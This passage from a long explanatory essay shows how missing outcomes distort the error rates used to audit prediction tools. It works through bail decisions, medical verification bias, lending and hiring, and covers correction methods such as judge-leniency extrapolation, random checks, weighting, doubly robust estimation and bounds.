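The auditor gets the right error rates for group A but wrongly concludes that the tool flags harmless people in group A twice as often as in group B, and that it misses a far larger share of offenders in group B. Both gaps appear because the judges' decisions left most of group B's flagged defendants out of the data. Collecting ten times as many cases in the same way would not remove the gaps, and would make the auditor more confident in them.

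If having a label depends only on the flag, the size of the distortion follows a simple rule. Let $r_1$ be the share of flagged people who have a label and $r_0$ the share of unflagged people who do. Then

$$\frac{FPR_{obs}}{1-FPR_{obs}} = \frac{FPR}{1-FPR}\cdot\frac{r_1}{r_0}, \qquad \frac{FNR_{obs}}{1-FNR_{obs}} = \frac{FNR}{1-FNR}\cdot\frac{r_0}{r_1}.$$

In group B, $r_1/r_0$ is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. Multiplying the true odds of a wrong flag, 20 to 80, by this ratio gives odds of about 11 to 100, or a rate of 10%.

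The same arithmetic can hide a gap in the true error rates. Suppose the tool treats group B worse, with a false positive rate of 36% and a false negative rate of 16%, and the judges behave as before. Group B's observed false positive and false negative rates are then 20% and 30%, identical to group A's. The tool appears to satisfy equalized odds exactly, although it is nearly twice as likely to flag a harmless person in group B as one in group A. An auditor who also checked positive predictive value would find 50% in group B and 60% in group A, which is a reason to look further.

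Positive predictive value stays unbiased here. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values for medical tests are unbiased when only the test result determines who gets checked. Likewise, when release depends only on the flag, the released defendants with flags are a fair sample of everyone with a flag. But if officials also use other information about the person, predictive values become biased too.

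Judges also have information from hearing the defendant and the lawyers. Suppose they still detain 60% of group B's flagged defendants, but now detain 70% of those who would offend and 45% of those who would not. Of the 140 flagged people they release, 63 go on to offend, so the observed positive predictive value falls from 60% to 45%. The observed false negative rate rises to 56%. The better the judges are at recognising dangerous people, the worse the tool's flags look, and an auditor cannot tell from the court's records whether a low predictive value comes from a poor tool or from the judges' good decisions.

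### Dropping people, or counting them as zeros

The audit above left out anyone without a label. Credit analysts often do this and call it the "known good-bad" approach, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). The paper adds that most methods for making predictions fair cannot handle the missing cases.

Other analysts count missing outcomes as negatives. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe medical datasets that record every untested patient as healthy. They call the result "disparate censorship" when doctors test some groups less than others, as with women and heart disease. If a model correctly flags a woman for heart disease but no doctor tests her, she counts as a false positive.

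Treating detained defendants in the same way, as people who would not have offended, changes the audit of the two groups completely.

| | True rate in both groups | Without unlabelled people (A, B) | Unlabelled people as non-offenders (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 20%, 10% | 22%, 32% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30%, 49% | 30%, 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60%, 60% | 54%, 24% |

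The two auditors have the same tool, judges and defendants, but one would conclude that the tool is harsher on harmless people in group A, and the other that it is harsher on those in group B. An audit report that gives a false positive rate is therefore of little use unless it explains how it handled people with no outcome.

Real distortions can be much smaller than in these examples. Arnold and his co-authors built an algorithm from the New York data and compared strict and lenient judges to correct for the missing outcomes. They estimated that the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The uncorrected estimate, from released defendants alone, was only 1.2 points lower. One possible explanation is that judges responded to risk similarly in both groups. Both groups' error rates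 would then shift in the same direction, and the difference between them would change little even if the rates themselves were well off. The result comes from one city with a high release rate, so an auditor elsewhere would need to check whether it holds.

Missing outcomes can affect legal decisions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based on observed outcomes may mislead officials deciding whether a system is "appropriately" accurate under the EU's AI Act. Under American employment law, even a job-related selection method is unlawful if another would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. To compare the two, a court needs to know how the alternative would have performed on applicants the employer rejected.

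### Verification bias, the older name

Medical researchers called the same problem work-up bias in 1978 and verification bias in 1983. Because a definitive test may be expensive, painful or risky, doctors order it for patients they suspect have a disease and not for those who seem healthy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the blood test for PSA, a protein whose level prostate cancer can raise, as a typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they know little about cancer in men below it.

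One trial did biopsy men with low readings and found prostate cancer in 17% of those below 3 nanograms per millilitre, according to *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship*. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 men are below that level and that 30 of the 100 above it have cancer. If doctors biopsy only the 100, the test's false negative rate appears to be 0%. If 17% of the other 900 also have cancer, the test misses 153 of 183 cases, a false negative rate of 84%. The 0% is wrong, but 84% overstates the practical failure because many of those cancers would never have caused harm and the men in the trial differed in age and weight from those in other studies.

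In medical testing, the distortion usually runs in the opposite direction from bail. Doctors check flagged patients more often than unflagged ones, so $r_1$ is larger than $r_0$. As *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains, leaving out the unchecked patients makes a test look better at finding disease than it is and worse at identifying healthy people, so the observed false negative rate is too low and the observed false positive rate is too high.

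Using a weaker check for patients who seem healthy only partly solves this. In an American study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared during follow-up. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that giving the better check to patients with positive results and a different one to the rest can make a test look more accurate, both at detecting disease in people who have it and at clearing people who don't.

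Evaluations of medical AI have the same problem. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review from January 2026, calls verification bias the main limitation of the 13 studies it covers. Only seven of them linked women with clear scans to a cancer registry to find cancers that screening had missed. The other six reported only the cancers that screening had found. Surgeons usually have to remove a thyroid nodule, a lump in the thyroid gland, before a laboratory can confirm whether it is cancerous. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* concludes that AI tested only on patients who had surgery probably looks better than it would in ordinary practice, where far fewer nodules are cancerous.

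### Missing labels, wrong labels and changed outcomes

Researchers often confuse selective labels with two other problems, labels that are present but wrong and decisions that change the outcome they were supposed to anticipate. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate the three problems in *Ground(less) Truth* and argue that each needs its own assumptions and remedies.

Some labels would be wrong even if judges released everybody, because court records, like those in the COMPAS data, show arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crimes. If judges released all the defendants in the example above, and police caught 80% of offenders in group A and 40% in group B, the observed false positive rates would be 24% in group A and 30% in group B, because a correctly flagged offender whom police never catch counts as a false positive. The observed false negative rate would be 30% in both groups,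 as long as police were equally likely to catch flagged and unflagged offenders. Releasing more people would not close the gap in false positive rates, but better information about who commits crimes would.

A useful test for wrong labels, from a paper by Chouldechova and others that Guerdan and his co-authors discuss, is to ask what would still be worrying about a model that predicted the recorded outcome perfectly. A perfect predictor of arrest would still overlook every offender the police miss, and a perfect predictor of a manager's reviews would reproduce the manager's prejudices. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) points out that a fairness audit is unreliable if the labels in its test data are wrong. Medical labels can be wrong too, because even a biopsy can miss a cancer. In one study of men who had died of other causes, a biopsy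 with 12 samples found only 36% to 53% of prostate cancers, depending on where in the prostate the samples came from.

Missing labels and wrong labels are easy to confuse because an analyst who fills gaps with zeros can turn a missing label into a wrong one. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) tests what it calls the selective label problem by making some fraud labels wrong. It finds that wrong labels that raise a disadvantaged group's apparent fraud rate tend to make models less fair to that group, and that wrong labels that lower the rate can make models fairer to it. Because the labels in these tests were wrong rather than missing, the results do not show what happens when an outcome is absent.

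When a flag is meant to get someone help, the decision can change the outcome. Statisticians write $Y(1)$ for what would happen to a person with the help and $Y(0)$ for what would happen without it, and a person's record can never contain both. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would become seriously ill without extra care. If the care programme prevents half of those illnesses, the record shows 30 sick patients, and the model's positive predictive value looks like 30% when it should be 60%, even though every patient has an accurate label. Guerdan and his co-authors cite research showing that ordinary evaluation of such programmes understates the risk for the people who respond best to the help.

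A harmful decision can also change outcomes. Research on bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade found that detention increased crime afterwards. An auditor therefore can't fill the gaps in bail data by counting the crimes detained defendants commit after they leave jail, because those crimes are poor evidence of what the defendants would have done if they had not been detained.

After a cardiac arrest, doctors estimate whether an unconscious patient will recover, and they may withdraw life support if they expect no recovery. If the patient then dies, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. If the hospital records the death as a failure to recover, that label may be wrong, and the doctors' own decision produced it. A model that always agreed with the doctors would then look almost perfect. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual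 Outcomes* (2026) therefore scores models separately on patients whose outcome is certain and on patients whose recovery nobody could observe. For the second group, it relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened if life support had continued.

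## Can random variation in decisions recover the true error rates?

An auditor cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In many courts, however, a rota decides which judge hears a case, so another judge might have released the same defendant. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment. When cases reach strict and lenient officials by rota or chance, the officials' caseloads are comparable. The lenient judges' files therefore include outcomes for the kind of defendants the strict judges detained.

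### Contraction

The small lender that D'Amour advised could test a stricter model on its records but not a more lenient one. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and her co-authors, presents a method based on this asymmetry, called contraction.

Suppose a rota assigns 1,000 comparable defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 270 miss court or are arrested again (misconduct). The strict judge releases 700, of whom 175 commit misconduct. The analyst ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the model's risk score and treats the riskiest 200 as detained. That leaves 700 people, as many as the strict judge released, and the outcome is known for all of them. If 160 of them committed misconduct, the model's ranking would have produced 15 fewer cases than the strict judge's decisions at the same release rate. Comparing the two at different release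 rates would be meaningless, because detaining more people can reduce misconduct even without better predictions.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied contraction to New York City's bail courts, measuring misconduct mainly by missed court dates. They grouped judges by leniency and asked what would have happened if a model had chosen the extra people whom the stricter groups jailed. The model could have matched the stricter judges' reduction in misconduct while jailing only 48.2% as many extra people. If it had jailed just as many, the reduction would have been 75.8% larger. The stricter judges had jailed many low-risk defendants, not just the next riskiest.

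The study's better-known estimates are that a model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. These come from a simulation in which the model chooses whom to jail from all defendants, including those the judges detained. The researchers filled in the detained defendants' missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records, so these estimates rest on more assumptions than the contraction results.

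Contraction cannot test a release rate above the most lenient judge's. It uses only that judge's cases, which may be few, and assumes the model would also have detained everyone she detained. If the model would have released some of them, the analyst is testing the model and the judge together.

The error rates depend on how many of the 100 people the lenient judge detained would have committed misconduct, which is unknown. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so the total among her 1,000 defendants is between 270 and 370. The strict judge's cases give a wider range, from 175 to 475. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that the most lenient decision-maker gives the highest lower limit, provided she is the most lenient in every kind of case. If her 100 detainees count as flagged, the model's false negative rate is between 43% and 59%,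 and its false positive rate is between 14% and 26%.

### Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone

To replace these ranges with single figures, Arnold and colleagues imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everybody. If the rota sent her a representative share of cases, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so they estimate her misconduct rate from the real judges' figures.

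Researchers plot one point for each judge, with the share of defendants released on the horizontal axis and the share of those released who commit misconduct on the vertical axis. The points tend to rise to the right because lenient judges release riskier people. Researchers then fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. In the example, the strict judge releases 70% of defendants, of whom 25% commit misconduct, and the lenient judge releases 90%, of whom 30% do. The line through these two points reaches 32.5% at full release. That implies 325 cases of misconduct in every 1,000 defendants, including 55 among the 100 the lenient judge detains. The model's false negative rate would then be 160 of 325, or 49%, and its false positive rate 135 of 675, or 20%.

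Arnold and his co-authors don't assume that the model would have flagged everyone a lenient judge detained. They extend a second line, for the share of released defendants whom the model recommended for release and who then committed misconduct. Drawing both lines for white and for Black defendants supplies four quantities. For each group, $\mu$ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released, and $\rho$ is the share who would do so *and* whom the model recommends for release. The share recommended for release, $R$, needs no estimating, because the model scores everybody. With a flag meaning a recommendation to detain, the error rates are

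$$FNR = \frac{\rho}{\mu}, \qquad FPR = 1-\frac{R-\rho}{1-\mu}.$$

The New York data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants without using race as an input, and set its threshold so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same rate as the judges. Among released defendants, 26.6% of white and 33.2% of Black defendants committed misconduct. Extrapolating to a release rate of 100% raises the estimated shares to 34.6% and 43.6%.

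Those last two figures come from a local linear fit, a flexible curve that gives most weight to nearby judges. Arnold and colleagues also tried a straight line and a quadratic curve. Putting their published estimates into the two formulas gives the error rates in the table.

| | Straight line | Quadratic curve | Local linear curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct (white, Black) | 34%, 40% | 32%, 39% | 35%, 44% |
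| False negative rate (white, Black) | 61%, 51% | 67%, 41% | 65%, 49% |
| False positive rate (white, Black) | 13%, 20% | 16%, 14% | 15%, 17% |
| Gap in release recommendations at equal risk | 8.6 points | 8.0 points | 7.9 points |

The gap in the last row favours white defendants and is about 8 points whichever curve the researchers used. The raw gap in recommendations was 10.4 points, so differences in risk explain only about a quarter of it. The 1.2-point difference between the corrected and uncorrected estimates is at the edge of statistical significance.

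The separate error rates are much less stable. With a straight line, the model wrongly flags 20% of harmless Black defendants and 13% of harmless white ones. With a quadratic curve, it wrongly flags a slightly larger share of harmless white defendants than of harmless Black ones. So ProPublica's question about COMPAS, whether harmless Black defendants are more likely to be flagged, has no firm answer for this model. Most of the gap comes from the other error. Among defendants who would go on to commit misconduct, the model recommends release for about 65% of white defendants and only 49% of Black defendants. Arnold and his co-authors found that this difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference among harmless defendants was not. They warn that an auditor who checked only equal opportunity could miss the discrimination.

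*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024; journal version 2025) uses the same idea to build a model as well as to audit one. A conventional risk score, fitted to released defendants, was 2.5 points (8%) higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The inputs caused the gap; for example, Black defendants were more likely to have a past felony conviction than white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct.

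Correcting only for the missing outcomes cut the model's mean squared error (the average squared distance between score and outcome) by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap. The researchers then subtracted from each input the part that differed by race at equal risk. This closed the gap, and the error was still 12.1% below the conventional model's. They call the combination a rare "free lunch". A court that used it might face a legal challenge, though, because the adjustment requires knowing each defendant's race.

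The gain in accuracy deserves some caution. Nobody can directly measure the squared error for detained defendants, so the researchers estimated it from the same extended lines they used to fit the corrected model. A model chosen to minimise that estimate will score well on it, and if the lines are wrong, the 12.1% figure will be wrong too.

### What could bend the line

Everything above depends on the rota that assigns New York judges to shifts in each courthouse, so Arnold and his co-authors compared only cases from the same court and period. They checked whether a defendant's age, record or charges predicted the judge's leniency, and found almost no relationship. The largest difference in Black defendants' records was for those with a recent rearrest, whose judges had release rates about 0.04 percentage points lower. They also left out more than half of all arraignments, mostly cases that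 nearly any judge would have dismissed, and checked that lenient judges did not have more cases excluded. These tests cover only what courts record, but a rota seems unlikely to sort defendants by something that doesn't appear in their records.

Extending the line beyond the data is a bigger worry. Some New York judges release 85% or more of their defendants, but past that point there are no data, and the line is extrapolated to people whom even the most lenient judges usually jail. The line implies that 61% of the detained white defendants and 67% of the detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released, about twice the rate among those who were released. With the quadratic curve, the figures are about 49% and 54%. Nobody can check which is closer. In a city whose most lenient judge released half of all defendants, the line would have to extend much further beyond the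 data, and the choice of curve could determine the result.

The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release, but judges can also set bail. About 14% of the released defendants in New York had paid money bail, which gave them a financial reason to appear in court. If strict judges ask for bail more often, the defendants they release will commit less misconduct than they would have without conditions. The line would then rise too steeply and overstate the risk posed by the people in jail. Arnold and his co-authors regard the assumption as standard and cite earlier studies that support it.

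The method requires no assumption about how judges think. A judge may be soft on drug cases and hard on theft, as long as the overall trend across judges continues to the edge of the graph. The same approach could work for doctors, benefit examiners or child protection investigators if cases reach them at random. In the imaginary benefit office, the officer who investigates the most claims would correspond to the lenient judge. But variation between officers reveals outcomes only for people whose files reach them, not for the 9,330 claims that the model did not flag.

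### Checking people by lot

An office that wants outcomes for unflagged people can check a random sample of them. This method doesn't need a cutoff, because the sample is representative. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, audits a random sample of returns, regardless of whether its selection systems flag them, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid.

Suppose the benefit office checks one unflagged claim in ten, or 933 claims, and counts each result ten times. On average it finds 2 of the 20 ineligible claimants it had missed, which gives the correct false negative rate of 10%. But about one time in eight it would find none and report 0%, and if it found four, it would report 18%. The false positive rate comes out at 5.0% every time, because a few more or fewer misses hardly change the number of eligible claimants. A small random check is therefore enough to correct the false positive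 rate, but estimating the false negative rate may take thousands of checks when misses are rare.

The burden falls on honest people. About 931 of the 933 would be eligible, nearly twice as many as the 490 whom the model wrongly flags. A claimant could fairly ask why the state is investigating her without grounds for suspicion. One reply is that a lottery spreads the burden, whereas a model tends to flag the same people at every review. The office could also reduce the burden by checking records it already holds before contacting anyone, continuing payments during the enquiry and compensating people for their time. HMRC could have compared a random sample of the 195,738 unmatched families in its pilot with wage records, without contacting most of them.

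Random selection supplies missing labels but doesn't correct wrong ones, so even a light check has to be accurate. If the office treats a missing reply as proof of ineligibility, as HMRC often did, and 2% of honest claimants don't answer the letter, the random sample would contain about 19 honest claimants recorded as ineligible alongside the 2 who really are. The estimated false negative rate would then be 54% instead of 10%.

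When misses are common, a much smaller sample will do. In the earlier example, 17% of the 900 men with low PSA readings had prostate cancer. Biopsies on a random 100 of them would find about 17 cancers, enough to show that the blood test misses most cases. But biopsies carry risks, so doctors can do this only with volunteers in a trial, who may differ from other patients.

### Approving people by lot

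A lender can learn whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. In the earlier example, a lender's model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 good borrowers in group A and 320 of 800 in group B, but the lender's records showed a false positive rate of 0% in both groups because it refused everyone the model flagged. If the lender approved one in ten flagged applicants at random, it would find about 8 good borrowers in group A and 32 in group B. Multiplying these counts by ten estimates how many good borrowers were flagged. Dividing that estimate by the total number of good borrowers, flagged and unflagged, gives about 10% and 40%, the true rates.

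With the costs from the German loan dataset, where a default costs 5 units and a repaid loan earns 1, lending to 100 applicants who each have a 20% chance of default would lose about 20 units. At a 60% chance, it would lose 260. A lender can limit the loss by approving at random, say, one in five applicants just above the threshold and one in fifty of the riskiest, then weighting the results to account for the different approval rates. If it approves no one from a group, it will again have no repayment data for that group. Better decisions later may also make up for the loss. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, notes that the common practice of updating a model only on accepted people may lead to worse decisions.

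Borrowers approved at random who then default may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them, and they did not choose to take part in an experiment. Rules on affordable lending may also forbid these loans. A lender can address some of these concerns by keeping the loans small, telling applicants about the trial and writing off the debt if they can't repay. Writing off the debt changes the experiment, though, since people may repay less when they know that default costs them nothing. The lottery may also seem unfair to applicants who are refused while others with the same score are approved, but they are no worse off than under the old rule, and the trial may lead the lender to approve more people like them.

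These replies don't carry over easily to bail. If a court released dangerous defendants at random, the people they hurt would not have agreed to the risk. Detaining harmless people at random would be worse, and would reveal nothing, because the outcome can be observed only after release. But the rota already assigns defendants to judges at random. In the New York data, being assigned to a judge whose release rate is 10 percentage points higher raises a defendant's own chance of release by 9.6 points. Studying the results adds no risk to what the court has already created.

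### Applicants who do not exist

Researchers can randomise the applicant's characteristics instead of the decision. In an audit study of hiring, they send employers matched fictitious applications that differ in one respect, such as age, and count how many get a callback (an invitation to interview). David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button sent 40,208 such résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Applicants aged about 50 received 18% fewer callbacks than applicants aged about 30, and those aged about 65 received 35% fewer.

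Sariola, Button and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used these results to test a common remedy for biased hiring models. They trained models to imitate the employers' callbacks, after deleting enough rejected older applicants from the training data to equalise the callback rates of the two age groups. They then compared how often the model selected applicants who, according to the label, should not have had a callback. (They call this the false positive rate because they treat a callback as the positive result. It is a mistake in the applicant's favour, so a higher rate is an advantage.)

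The employers' own labels record discrimination, so the researchers estimated how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback, and switched labels until both groups had the same callback rate, as one would expect for equally good résumés. One model seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 points when tested against the original labels, but favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points when tested against the repaired ones. A neural network favoured younger applicants by 9.5 points on the repaired labels. Training the first model on repaired labels as well reduced its gap to 1.7 points, with a small loss in accuracy.

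The change of sign is a serious warning for anyone who audits a hiring model against past hiring decisions, but the sizes are less certain. The models predicted callbacks poorly, and given one applicant who got a callback and one who did not, they ranked the first higher less than 60% of the time. As printed, the repair procedure also seems to do the reverse of its stated aim. Among rejected older applicants, it gives callbacks first to those whom being younger would have helped *least*. This may be a slip in the text, but if the software does the same, it repaired the wrong people's labels.

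An audit study also differs from a lottery in that it corrects biased labels, not missing ones. The researchers record each employer's response to every fictitious applicant, so no labels are missing. The study cannot show how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, which is the outcome a hiring firm lacks, and Sariola and her co-authors acknowledge that they have no measure of an applicant's true quality.

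Employers who receive these applications spend time, without having agreed to it, on people who do not exist, and a fictitious applicant could take an interview slot from a real one. Researchers reply that each opening received only about three résumés, and that employers who knew about the test would probably behave differently during it. That is a reasonable defence of an occasional study, but the practice would be harder to defend if every firm that sold or bought hiring software ran its own tests, because the same employers and job seekers would be affected many times over.

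## What can be learned when no decision was random?

Many institutions neither assign cases to staff at random nor have a budget for random checks. A bank's old files, for example, record repayment only for the loans its officers chose to make. An auditor who has only those files must assume something about the people whose outcomes are missing. If the assumption is wrong, the corrected error rate can be as misleading as the uncorrected one.

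### One person standing for several

In the two-group court example, judges released 40% of group B's flagged defendants and 90% of its unflagged ones. The tool's observed false positive rate was 10%, although the true rate was 20%. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by dividing each count of released people by their chance of release. A flagged defendant had a 40% chance, so each one released counts as 2.5 people, which represents herself and 1.5 similar people who were jailed.

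| Group B | Released | Chance of release | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would not offend | 56 | 0.4 | 140 |
| Not flagged, would not offend | 504 | 0.9 | 560 |
| Flagged, would offend | 84 | 0.4 | 210 |
| Not flagged, would offend | 81 | 0.9 | 90 |

The false positive rate is then 140 of 700, or 20%, and the false negative rate is 90 of 300, or 30%. Both are correct. A benefit office that checks one unflagged claim in ten and counts each result ten times uses the same method. The office chose its sampling rate, but the auditor has to estimate each defendant's chance of release from the judges' past decisions.

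Weighting works under two conditions, which Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova set out in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*:

- **Selection on observables:** the record contains everything that influenced the decision and also helps to predict the outcome.
- **Positivity:** every kind of person had some chance of getting a label.

Selection on observables fails if judges recognise some dangerous people from what they hear in court. Suppose again that they detain 70% of the flagged defendants who would offend but only 45% of those who would not. They still release 40% of flagged defendants overall, so the weights stay the same. But they now release 77 harmless flagged people instead of 56, and weighting turns the 77 into about 193. The estimated false positive rate is 26%, compared with 13% before weighting and a true rate of 20%. An estimate that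 was 7 points too low has become one that is 6 points too high, and the court's records contain nothing that would reveal the mistake. (The false negative rate does improve, from 56% to 36%, against a true rate of 30%.)

Weights also become unstable when the chance of a label is small. If judges released 2 of 100 defendants of a given kind, each of the two would count as 50 people, and a single arrest would add 50 arrests to the estimate. Chang and Wiens warn that this can easily happen in medicine, where a doctor may order a test for every patient with certain symptoms and for hardly anyone else.

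### Correcting a prediction with known outcomes

An auditor can instead train a model on the released defendants and use it to predict what the detained ones would have done. Lenders use this approach to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, and call it reject inference. Doubly robust estimation combines it with weighting. It starts with a prediction for everybody, then uses the released defendants to measure how far the predictions were off. If $m(x)$ is the predicted chance that a person with record $x$ would offend and $\pi(x)$ is the chance of release, the estimated number of offenders is

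$$\sum_{\text{everyone}} m(x) \;+\; \sum_{\text{released}} \frac{Y - m(x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

Group B has 350 flagged defendants, of whom 210 would offend. Suppose the model estimates each one's chance of offending at 50% instead of 60%, and so predicts 175 offenders. Among the 140 whom judges released, it predicts 70 offenders, but 84 offended. Each released defendant represents 2.5 flagged defendants, so the shortfall of 14 is multiplied by 2.5 to give 35. Adding this to 175 gives a corrected total of 210.

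Suppose the model is right, but the auditor wrongly believes that judges released 50% of flagged defendants. The model predicts 84 offenders among those released, and 84 offended, so there is no prediction error to correct and the wrong weight doesn't affect the estimate. If both the model and the weight are wrong, the estimate is 203, which is 7 too low. Prediction alone would have been 35 too low, and weighting alone 42 too low. The remaining error is roughly the product of the two relative errors, which is why the method tolerates moderate errors in both.

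Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this estimator to the case where a hospital wants to know how a model built elsewhere would perform on its own patients. Using a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions, they trained a model on one hospital's data and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. In a test with simulated outcomes, where they knew the true error, their estimator had the least bias at all three. Methods that corrected only for the difference in patients, or only for the missing outcomes, could give estimates far from the true error.

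They also tried four real outcomes, including low blood oxygen, that are known only if a clinician ordered a laboratory test in the first 12 or 24 hours. For some hospitals and outcomes, the uncorrected estimate of the model's error was well below their own, but nobody can check which is closer to the true error without results for the untested patients.

Doubly robust estimation does not help with unrecorded information, because both of its models are trained on the same recorded data. When Ulichney and Coston simulated an unrecorded factor that affected both testing and outcomes, every estimator they tried became more biased as the factor grew stronger. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar failure for related methods that combine a model's predictions for unlabelled records with corrections from labelled ones. In its experiment, expensive houses were two,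 five or ten times as likely as cheaper ones to have a recorded price, and none of the six methods gave valid estimates.

The same idea works much better when researchers choose at random which records to label. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, audited a model that identifies depression from health records, using a small labelled sample and many unlabelled records. Filling in the missing labels reduced the variance of their estimates by up to 64%, as much as having nearly three times as many labels would. But their method assumes that the labelled records are a random sample, and in a court's or a lender's files they are not.

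### A range instead of a single figure

If judges may have used hidden information, an auditor can still work out the highest and lowest error rates consistent with the data. In group B, judges detained 210 flagged and 65 unflagged people, and the court doesn't know what any of them would have done. The false positive rate is lowest if all 210 flagged people would have offended and none of the 65 others would, which gives 56 of 625, or 9%. It is highest in the opposite case, at 266 of 770, or 35%. The false negative rate could be from 22% (81 of 375) to 63% (146 of 230).

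These ranges need no assumptions, but they are often too wide to be conclusive. In group A, where judges detained only 10% of defendants, the false positive rate must be between 18% and 24%. The auditor cannot tell from these ranges in which group the tool flags harmless people more often.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, offer a compromise between assuming nothing and assuming that nothing is hidden. The analyst states how much the people without a label could differ from labelled people with the same record. If $\mu_1(x)$ is the share of labelled people with record $x$ who have the condition, the share among unlabelled people with that record must lie between

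$$\underline{\Gamma}\,\mu_1(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{\Gamma}\,\mu_1(x).$$

Setting both multipliers to 1 gives the same answer as weighting. The table uses other limits for group B in the original version of the example.

| What the auditor assumes about group B's detained defendants | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% to 35% | 22% to 63% |
| Between two-thirds and one and a half times as likely to offend as released people with the same flag status | 12% to 25% | 24% to 36% |
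| Between one and one and a half times as likely | 12% to 20% | 25% to 31% |
| Exactly as likely | 20% | 30% |

The third row suits a court, because judges try to detain dangerous people and probably do better than chance. But a limit can be too tight. In the version where judges recognise some dangerous defendants, 70% of the flagged people they detain would offend, 1.56 times the 45% among those they release. An auditor who assumed a ratio of at most 1.5 would report a false positive rate between 20.6% and 25.7%, which narrowly misses the true 20%.

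It can therefore be more useful to report how strong the hidden information would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues call this the breakdown level. In the same version of the example, weighting suggests that the tool wrongly flags 26% of harmless people in group B and 20% in group A. This gap disappears if flagged people in jail are 1.56 times as likely to offend as flagged people who were free. An auditor can publish that number so that readers can decide whether judges are that good at identifying who would offend.

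Rambachan and colleagues studied personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden information, the credit score looked more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how strong the hidden information would have to be for that difference to vanish among all applicants. In lending, both the bank and the applicant may have hidden information, because the bank decides whether to offer a loan and the applicant decides whether to accept it.

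Other data can suggest where to set the limits. A refused mortgage applicant may have a credit card, for example, and a default on the card is some evidence about whether they would have repaid the mortgage. An auditor who uses this evidence must assume that card payments predict mortgage payments as well for refused applicants as for accepted ones.

### Using a known base rate

An auditor sometimes knows how common the condition is in the whole population, perhaps from a health agency or from an estimate based on differences between judges. Suppose the court in the example knows that 30% of group B would offend if released. Of these 300 people, 165 were released, so the other 135 must be among the 275 in jail. This narrows the range for the false positive rate from 9–35% to 19–28%, and the range for the false negative rate from 22–63% to 27–49%.

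In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) used this kind of knowledge to study breast cancer. Their data covered 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large British health research database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of those tested. According to published statistics, the rate for all women in this group is about 2%.

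By the published figure, 2% of the whole group have cancer. Tested women with cancer make up about 1.5% of the group, so the remaining 0.5% must be among the 49% who had no test. An untested woman's risk is therefore about 1%, a third of a tested woman's. Without the published figure, the data would be compatible with any risk for untested women from 0% to 100%.

Balachandar and colleagues estimated individual risks with a model that allows for unrecorded factors, such as pain that a doctor noticed. They also assumed that some characteristics, such as height, affect a woman's chance of being tested only through her risk. Among tested women, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the fifth with the lowest. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, doctors had by then diagnosed cancer in 4.1% of the highest-risk fifth and 1.6% of the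 lowest.

Without the 2% figure, the model estimated that the risk of breast cancer rises with age and later falls, which contradicts medical evidence. Britain invites women to routine screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to be at unusually high risk. The model had applied a pattern among these women to everyone.

The method relies on the published national cancer rate, but people volunteer for the UK Biobank, and their rate may differ. In addition, the check on untested women covers only those who returned.

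### When nobody was ever released

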